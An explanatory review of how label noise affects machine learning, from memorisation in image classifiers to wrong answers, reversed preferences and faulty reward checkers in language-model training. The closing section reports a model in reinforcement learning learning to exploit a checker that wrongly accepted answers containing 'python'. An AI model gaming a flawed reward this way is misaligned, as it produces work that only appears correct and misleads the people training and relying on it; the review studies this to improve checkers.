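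Wei and colleagues also found that networks memorise human errors more readily than artificial ones, probably because people tend to mislabel misleading pictures. This makes it harder to choose when to stop training. In *Learning with noisy labels using low-dimensional model trajectory*, Singla, Aeron and colleagues (2022) tested a regulariser that records the path of the weights during a first training run, then retrains the network using only the main directions of that path. When 45% of labels had changed to one adjacent class, the standard version depended heavily on when the recording stopped, and often did worse than ordinary training stopped at its best point. Restricting each direction to a small share of the weights made the method less sensitive to when the recording stopped, including on the worst human labels.

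### Why a single example can matter

A label that no other example supports may be an error, or it may belong to the only example of a rare subtype. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner often has to memorise such labels to reach the best possible accuracy.

Suppose the charity has one photograph of a white badger. If white badgers make up one in 50,000 animals, memorising the label should help with about one in 50,000 future photographs. If no similar animal appears again, memorising it won't help, but it will do almost no harm. The charity can't tell from one photograph which case applies, so memorising the label is the better choice, and the small gains add up when there are many rare subtypes.

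In Feldman's model, the learner does not know how common each subtype is and cannot reliably predict a subtype's label before seeing an example. If all labels are correct, its expected error is at least

lowest possible error + τ₁ × number of single examples it fails to fit

A single example is one whose subtype appears only once in the training data. The cost of failing to fit it is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

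where n is the number of examples, α is a subtype's share of the population, and E averages over the possible shares. This ratio is the expected share of a subtype that has appeared exactly once.

Feldman works through a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subtypes, in which the second most common subtype is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their subtype, and τ₁ is 0.47/n. With ten classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a learner that only guesses on these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

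Label noise reduces the benefit of memorising but doesn't always remove it. The increase in error from ignoring a single example is multiplied by the difference between the probability that its label is right and the probability of the most likely alternative. With two classes and a 20% chance of error, this factor is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The argument doesn't apply to a mislabelled fox among many similar foxes, because the other labels already show what it is.

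The accuracy lost by not memorising also depends on the data. The loss is negligible if almost no subtypes make up about 1/n of the data, since each subtype is then either well covered or too rare to matter. A good pre-trained model might also recognise a white badger without seeing a labelled one, which would weaken the case for memorising.

### Measuring the value of memorised examples

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the theory on real images. Its memorisation score is the probability that a network gives an example its label when that example is in the training set, minus the same probability when it is not. Retraining without each example would have taken millions of runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks on random 70% samples of the data and, for each example, compared the networks trained on it with those that were not.

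About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random pictures lowered it by 2.6. The high-scoring pictures included both mislabelled and unusual ones, so the useful examples outweighed the harmful ones. But the difference of less than one point suggests that many memorised examples contribute little.

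Feldman and Zhang also looked for memorised training pictures that strongly affected particular test pictures. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 test pictures, of which 774 depended on a single training picture. Removing the training pictures in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, reduced overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5% and accuracy on the affected test pictures from 72% to 45%. In most pairs, the two pictures looked alike. However, the strongest effects nearly always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, so part of the benefit of memorisation reflects how people collected the data.

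The experiments by Arpit and colleagues seem to contradict the theory, since dropout made random labels harder to fit without reducing accuracy on real data. Feldman replies that almost all their regularised networks still fitted the real training labels nearly perfectly but reached at most 78% accuracy on new data, so they must have memorised many labels. Researchers also disagree about what Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores measure. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found no correlation on CIFAR-100 between these scores and how well a network could predict random labels. It argues that the scores measure generalisation directly, and that less memorisation does not by itself mean better generalisation.

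### How penalties and filters lose the same examples

A strong penalty underfits an unusual correct example, and a strict filter deletes it. In the earlier linear model of 100 similar foxes and one odd-looking badger, the distance penalty at λ² = 10 made the model classify the badger as a fox. A filter based on that model would remove the badger along with the 20 mislabelled foxes.

Without the filter, weakening the penalty to λ² = 1 corrected this mistake. After filtering, the same change gives the badger a score of +0.33, so the model still classifies it as a fox. No penalty can correct this, because only foxes remain in this part of the data. An overly strong penalty is therefore easier to correct than an overly strict filter, as long as the charity keeps the original data and tests the model on unusual animals.

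Differential privacy gives a rough idea of how much strict limits on memorisation can reduce accuracy. It protects people's data by limiting how much any one training example can affect the model. Feldman cites a study in which the same models scored 99.2% on MNIST without this protection and 98% with it. On pictures of house numbers, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.7%. Private training also adds random noise, so forgetting rare examples may not explain the whole drop. Feldman also points to evidence that accuracy falls more for groups with less data. The charity could miss this if it looked only at overall accuracy.

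### Protecting rare examples

Setting a separate threshold for each class can stop a filter from removing most of a rare class, but it doesn't protect a rare subtype within a common class, such as white badgers, because the same threshold applies to the whole class. In tests by George and colleagues, filtering each class separately made little difference on most datasets. Exempting rare classes from filtering is also risky, because *Data-Centric Long-Tailed Image Recognition* (2023) cites evidence that wrong labels in such classes can harm a model.

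If nearly all the other photographs were labelled correctly, confident learning would at least keep the correctly labelled wet foxes. A model that had learned the label frequencies would give each wet fox a probability of 30% for "fox" and 70% for "badger". Both are below the method's thresholds, which would be close to 100%, so it would keep all 100 photographs, including the 70 with wrong labels.

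The evidence for augmentation is more promising. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) built versions of CIFAR in which 20% of the examples were unusual, 20% had randomly shuffled labels and 60% were typical. They tracked the probability that a network gave to each example's label. Without augmentation, the unusual and mislabelled examples were indistinguishable by the end of training. With random flips and crops, the network learned the unusual examples sooner, while most mislabelled ones kept low probabilities. This is probably because altered copies help a network learn what an unusual animal looks like, whereas copies of a mislabelled fox still resemble correctly labelled foxes.

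The separation was clearest when the researchers augmented only the 20% of examples with the lowest probabilities, reselecting them at each epoch. The table gives test accuracy for the datasets whose unusual examples they selected with an existing measure of how poorly each picture fits with the rest.

| Augmentation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 42.7% |
| All examples | 77.0% | 60.4% |
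| Lowest 20% only | 85.4% | 56.4% |

Either kind of augmentation was much better than none, but the targeted version outperformed the other only on CIFAR-10. D'souza and colleagues did not run a filter afterwards, so they did not measure how many unusual examples augmentation would have saved from removal. They also used random wrong labels, so they did not test errors that follow a pattern. If 70 of 100 wet foxes are labelled "badger", for example, augmentation adds more wet foxes with that label.

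Human review can correct the model as well as the labels. A reviewer who looked at the 30 flagged wet foxes would see that the labels were right and the model was wrong, and would then know to look for the other 70. The reviewer could also recognise the white badger and keep it. Reviewing the most suspect 10% of the charity's photographs, at ten seconds each, would take about 14 hours.

In a related task, *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) reports large gains on rare objects after people labelled only 3% of the remaining data. Its method separates rare objects from those that are hard to recognise, because ordinary measures of uncertainty pick out both. These objects had no human labels beforehand, so the result supports spending annotators' time on rare cases but does not test how well review catches wrong labels. Review fails when the reviewers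 share the original annotators' mistakes, as with the about 240 CIFAR pictures that all three workers gave the same wrong label.

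## What has been found for large language models?

Large language models train in several stages, and a wrong label means something different in each. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Each token is the label for the text before it, so garbled text supplies bad labels. In fine-tuning, the label is a sample answer, which may be wrong. In preference training, the label marks which of two answers is better, and an error reverses them. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes its own answers and earns a reward when one matches a reference answer. If the reference is wrong, the model earns the reward for a wrong answer and gets none for correct ones.

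### Garbled text in pretraining

Text from the web includes nonsense caused by decoding errors and neglected websites. To measure the effect of this nonsense, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on about eight billion tokens of web text, with added random tokens making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. The model trained without the added tokens shows what a perfect filter would achieve.

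The loss on clean held-out text was only 0.2% higher with 5% noise and about 1% higher with 20%. These figures overstate the harm from the nonsense itself, because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the one with 20% noise saw a fifth less real text. The gap narrowed when Ru and colleagues compared models that had seen the same amount of real text.

They explain the result by assuming that nonsense and real text never look alike, so a model can treat them separately. Let p₁ be the probability that a model trained on clean text typically gives to the correct next token in real text, and p₂ the probability it gives to the next token in nonsense. Suppose that raising p₂ by ε/k means lowering p₁ by ε. If a share α of the data is noise, a small change of this kind lowers the overall loss only if

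α > kp₂/(p₁ + kp₂)

Below this threshold, the best model for the mixed data is the same as for clean text. The factor k grows at least in proportion to 1/p₂, so the threshold does not shrink to zero even when the noise is very hard to predict. A mislabelled fox is different because it looks like correctly labelled foxes, so fitting its label also affects the predictions for them. The argument applies to the best possible model, not the one that training reaches.

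The noise also did little harm to later uses of the model. On four text classification tasks, a simple classifier using the model's features averaged 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise. But when the random tokens came from a narrow range, which made them easier to predict, the average was 69.8%, even though the loss on clean text was lower than with the original noise. Noise that has little effect on the loss can therefore still harm performance on other tasks.

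These results apply to nonsense, not to fluent text that is false or badly written. The experiments also did not compare filtering with an unfiltered model whose regularisation was tuned for each noise level. But for this kind of noise, the unfiltered model performed almost as well as the perfectly filtered one even without tuning, so neither defence could have improved it much.

### Wrong answers in fine-tuning

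Wrong answers do much more damage in fine-tuning. For *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2 (0.5 billion weights) and Llama-2 (7 billion). They corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples by reversing the label of a review, or by replacing the answer to a question or the translation of a sentence with an unrelated one. In other runs, they left the answers unchanged and added typing or grammatical errors to the inputs.

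The table gives accuracy for the reviews and standard measures of overlap with the correct text for the other two tasks.

| Task and model | No errors | 20% wrong answers | 30% wrong answers | 40% wrong answers | Typos in 40% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
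| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

Typos barely mattered, but wrong answers usually did. However, Llama-2's scores did not fall steadily as the noise rose. On questions, it did far better with 40% wrong answers than with 30%, so some of these differences are probably due to chance variation between runs.

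Reviews have only two possible labels, so a noise rate of 40% is close to the 50% at which the labels carry no information. Unrelated translations rarely agree with each other, which may be why they did so little harm. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the wrong answers to questions agreed just as rarely and did much more damage.

Limiting the number of trainable weights did not help in the one case tested. With 40% of the review labels wrong, GPT-2 scored 75.5% with full fine-tuning and 73.9% with LoRA, the parameter-efficient method that had resisted symmetric noise in BERT. The study did not test a filter, so it does not show whether removing the wrong labels would help more than better tuning.

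### Garbled instructions with correct answers

Errors in the instructions can be useful. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 72 billion weights on about 123,000 examples. They garbled instructions by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words, and the share of garbled instructions ranged from none to all. They left the answers unchanged, so the noise was in the inputs rather than the labels.

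Most of the effects were small. After training with all the instructions garbled, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 scored 78.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 78.1% after training on the original instructions. The lead of the model trained on garbled instructions grew to 1.4 points when the test instructions were garbled too. On grade-school mathematics with normal instructions, that model scored 82.0%, against 82.3% for the one trained on the original instructions.

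Alajrami and colleagues compare the garbling to regularisation because it discourages a model from relying on exact wording. It is also a form of data augmentation. The rest of the input often reveals the task anyway, as when a question comes with two answer options.

The runs with the original instructions show that perfect repair would usually have achieved little or nothing. However, the researchers did not test removing the garbled examples or tune the models separately for each noise level, so this study also lacks a comparison of filtering with a tuned baseline.

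### Filtering single tokens

A filter can also remove part of an answer. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Token-Level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-Tuning Datasets*, developed XTF, which excludes a token in the sample answer from the training loss if it meets any of three conditions:

- It has an unusually low attention score, which suggests that the model makes little use of it.
- The model already gives it a probability above 95%.
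- Its meaning is far from the subject of the task.

XTF was tested on seven models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The table shows average accuracy over ten combinations of model and fine-tuning method.

| Method | Grade-school mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.1% | 30.4% |
| Twice as many epochs | 39.0% | 29.9% |
| Filtering whole examples | 41.4% | 31.4% |
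| XTF | 45.7% | 37.1% |

XTF's gains of 8.6 and 6.7 points over ordinary fine-tuning are large, but they are little evidence that it protects against wrong labels. The researchers added no errors to the datasets, and XTF does not check whether a token is correct. A token that the model already predicts with 95% confidence is probably right. Leaving it out directs training towards less familiar tokens, which could help even in a dataset with no wrong labels.

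All the methods kept the version of the model that did best on validation data, so ordinary fine-tuning benefited from early stopping. But all the methods used the same settings, and the gain in mathematics from doubling the epochs suggests that those settings did not suit ordinary fine-tuning particularly well. The experiment therefore compares filtering with a partly tuned baseline.

The scores also partly measure whether a model has learned how to present an answer. Llama-3.1 8B scored 4.6% on these mathematics problems without fine-tuning, 54.0% after ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights, and 58.7% with XTF. Alajrami and colleagues got 56.3% from the same model on the same benchmark without fine-tuning, by putting eight worked examples in the prompt.

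### Reversed preferences

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites noise rates of 19% to 37% in human preference labels. The researchers tested regularisation and filtering on a model with 770 million parameters that summarised posts and answered requests. They treated a larger model's scores of the outputs as the truth.

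They trained with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model on pairs of answers. If a and b are the amounts by which training has raised the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer, the loss for a pair is

−ln σ(β(a − b))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training raises a and lowers b, so a reversed label teaches the model to favour the worse answer. A larger β is a stronger penalty on moving away from the starting model, because a smaller change in the probabilities is then enough to make the loss small.

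The trained model's win rate is how often its answers scored higher than the starting model's. Each additional ten percentage points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%, where the labels are random.

Strengthening regularisation by increasing β had little benefit and sometimes lowered the win rate, and more dropout clearly lowered it. Filtering improved the results for two of the three kinds of noise. The filter kept a pair only if σ(difference between the two true scores) exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, it discarded more than half of the pairs but consistently improved the results when pairs with similar true scores were more likely to be reversed. It did not help when every pair was equally likely to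 be reversed.

The filter removes pairs with close scores rather than pairs with wrong labels. In one of the simulations, a pair whose scores differ by d has its label reversed with probability σ(−d/γ), where γ = 0.9 gives a noise rate of 20% for summaries. The probability of reversal is 36% for a difference of 0.5 and 10% for a difference of 2. The threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a difference of 1.39, so every remaining pair has less than an 18% chance of having a reversed label. This is the "keep easy" strategy that Dohmatob and colleagues studied, which does not work on symmetric noise.

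This experiment comes closer than most to a fair comparison because Gao and colleagues varied the regularisation of the unfiltered model. But they only strengthened it, one method at a time, and do not report retuning it after filtering. Their filter also used the true scores, which nobody has in practice. A filter based on estimated scores would misjudge some pairs, possibly the same ones the annotators got wrong. A full comparison between a realistic filter and a tuned baseline is therefore still missing.

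At the same noise rate, the three kinds of noise harmed the unfiltered model about equally in these experiments. Other evidence suggests that the pattern of errors can matter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites work on preference-based reinforcement learning in which errors that depended on features of the options made a leading noise-robust method perform significantly worse in some settings. In those settings, a method with no special treatment of noise often did better.

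### When a wrong reference answer matters

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a wrong reference answer affects the model only if the model sometimes produces that answer. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several answers to each problem and gives each a reward of 1 or 0. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, then makes answers whose result is positive more likely.

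Suppose a model answers a problem eight times. Five answers are correct, two match a wrong reference answer and one is wrong in another way. Answers that match the reference get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. After normalisation, the two matching answers get +1.73 each and the other six get −0.58 each. Training therefore makes the model less likely to give the correct answer. If no answer had matched the reference, all eight would have got zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

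Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call the first kind of wrong reference active and the second inactive. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which has four billion weights, on 800 mathematics problems. Their active noise consisted of wrong answers the model was producing at the time. With 10% of the references wrong, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% under inactive noise and 38.2% under active noise. With 90% wrong, accuracy was 36.2% under inactive noise and 21.7% under active noise, compared with 24.8% before training.

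They also compared several defences at a noise rate of 50%. The confidence penalty, like label smoothing, discourages very certain predictions. The last row shows their own method, online label refinement. It replaces a reference with the model's most common answer if that answer has been growing more common and has also been the most common over the course of training.

| Method | Active noise, mathematics | Active noise, other subjects | Inactive noise, mathematics | Inactive noise, other subjects |
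|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.5% | 49.1% | 36.1% | 57.2% |
| Confidence penalty | 36.6% | 56.2% | 38.1% | 58.4% |
| Label smoothing | 35.1% | 42.4% | 37.9% | 57.9% |
| Small-loss selection | 18.1% | 22.9% | 36.6% | 51.6% |
| Random selection | 34.8% | 35.5% | 38.0% | 55.0% |
| Online label refinement | 41.9% | 53.9% | 44.9% | 61.0% |

Small-loss selection works well for image classifiers but performed very badly under active noise. In GRPO, a small loss often means that all the answers to a problem received the same reward, so the filter tends to keep problems from which the model learns nothing. Filters designed for classification may therefore fail in reinforcement learning.

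Relabelling did best in three of the four columns, and the confidence penalty beat it by 2.3 points in the fourth. Relabelling has an advantage over filtering under inactive noise. GRPO already gets no signal from the affected problems, so removing them would mainly save computing time, whereas correcting their reference answers makes them useful again. In the run with active noise that the researchers examined, more than 90% of the replacement answers were correct.

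Ignoring the references also worked surprisingly well. A method that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer scored 36.9% in mathematics and 57.7% in other subjects, higher than GRPO did when half of the references were wrong.

In the main results, only online label refinement had its settings tuned, and the comparison does not include a model trained on just the 400 problems with correct references. The experiment therefore shows that simple filters can fail, but not how a perfect filter would compare with a tuned regulariser.

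### How much reward noise is tolerable?

Published results on reward noise seem to conflict. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the type of error explains most of the disagreement. Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at rate ρ₊ and rejects correct ones at rate ρ₋, independently of anything else about the answer. The average reward is then ρ₊ for a wrong answer and 1 − ρ₋ for a correct one. The difference is

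J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

Subtracting the group's average removes anything that all the answers share, so the noise multiplies the useful signal by J. When both error rates equal ρ, J is 1 − 2ρ, the same factor as for symmetric label noise.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that noise mostly slows learning when J is positive, but that extra computing cannot fix training when J is zero or negative. For the same J, accepting wrong answers tends to do more harm than rejecting correct ones. In one set of programming experiments summarised by Gupta and Joshi, a model trained with correct rewards scored 20.8. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors involved rejecting correct programs and 14.6 when most involved accepting wrong ones.

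Some models can tolerate a great deal of random noise. A review by Gupta and Joshi cites a study in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, even though rewards were reversed on 40% of the training questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions, although J was still 0.4. Results from Qwen models may not apply to other models, and 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used a Qwen model.

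Regularisation can make the harm from random noise permanent. Many systems penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Noise weakens the reward signal but not this penalty, so at J = 0.2 the penalty is roughly five times as strong relative to the signal. The model then settles closer to where it began, and longer training may not undo this effect. A penalty tuned on correct rewards may therefore be too strong for noisy ones. *Rate or Fate?* recommends the KL penalty for stability, but not as a substitute for a better checker.

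### Wrong references that follow the model's mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenge the more optimistic results. Earlier researchers had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using its own rejected answers as references. These were supposedly all wrong, yet the model came within 5% of the accuracy it reached with correct references. When Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

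They then used GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection to remove the correct answers, which made up at least 16% of the dataset. Training on the remaining 12,769 problems gave accuracy on MATH-500 that was 9 points lower than training on correct references, and no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format.

Averaged over five benchmarks, the loss grew steadily with the noise rate, from 1.5 points at 10% noise to 9.8 points at 100%. The first 10% of noise therefore caused about 15% of the loss seen when every reference was wrong. This is a real loss, but "destructive" describes the high noise rates better than the low ones.

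At 50% noise, none of five modified algorithms was consistently more than 2 points better than GRPO, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct references. One of them corrects for random reward errors and was given the true noise rate. It probably failed because these errors were not random. The wrong references came from the model's own mistakes, which it is likely to repeat, and each problem had the same wrong reference every time it came up.

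According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that entirely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gain largely vanished on newer problems and did not carry over to other model families. One explanation is that Qwen's training data already included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, whereas Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct 3.8%. Part of the apparent tolerance of noise may therefore come from what the model learned before reinforcement learning.

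Zhu and Kang also tested real annotation errors, using a dataset of questions paired with database queries. They reviewed 600 examples and corrected 372. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion weights, training on the corrected examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than training on the originals. This shows the value of correcting labels, but they did not test removing the incorrect examples, which would have left only 228.

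The experiments used each modified algorithm's recommended settings and did not search for the best regularisation at each noise rate. Reinforcement learning also lacks a direct comparison between filtering and a tuned baseline on the unfiltered data.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Unlike a classifier trained on a fixed set of examples, a model in reinforcement learning produces its own examples and can move towards those that the checker gets wrong. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the same kind of error occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. The initial noise rate is a poor guide to how common such errors will become, because the model can learn to trigger them.

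Other checking errors do almost no harm. In a study of programming tasks, incomplete tests accepted some wrong programs and raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new tasks changed by only 0.2 points. The model did not produce more wrongly accepted programs over 800 training steps. An audit of 16 sampled programs per task could predict where the tests would fail, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs. Such repairs are likely to matter more once a model has begun to exploit the errors, so the checker needs testing on the model's current answers as well as its answers from before training.
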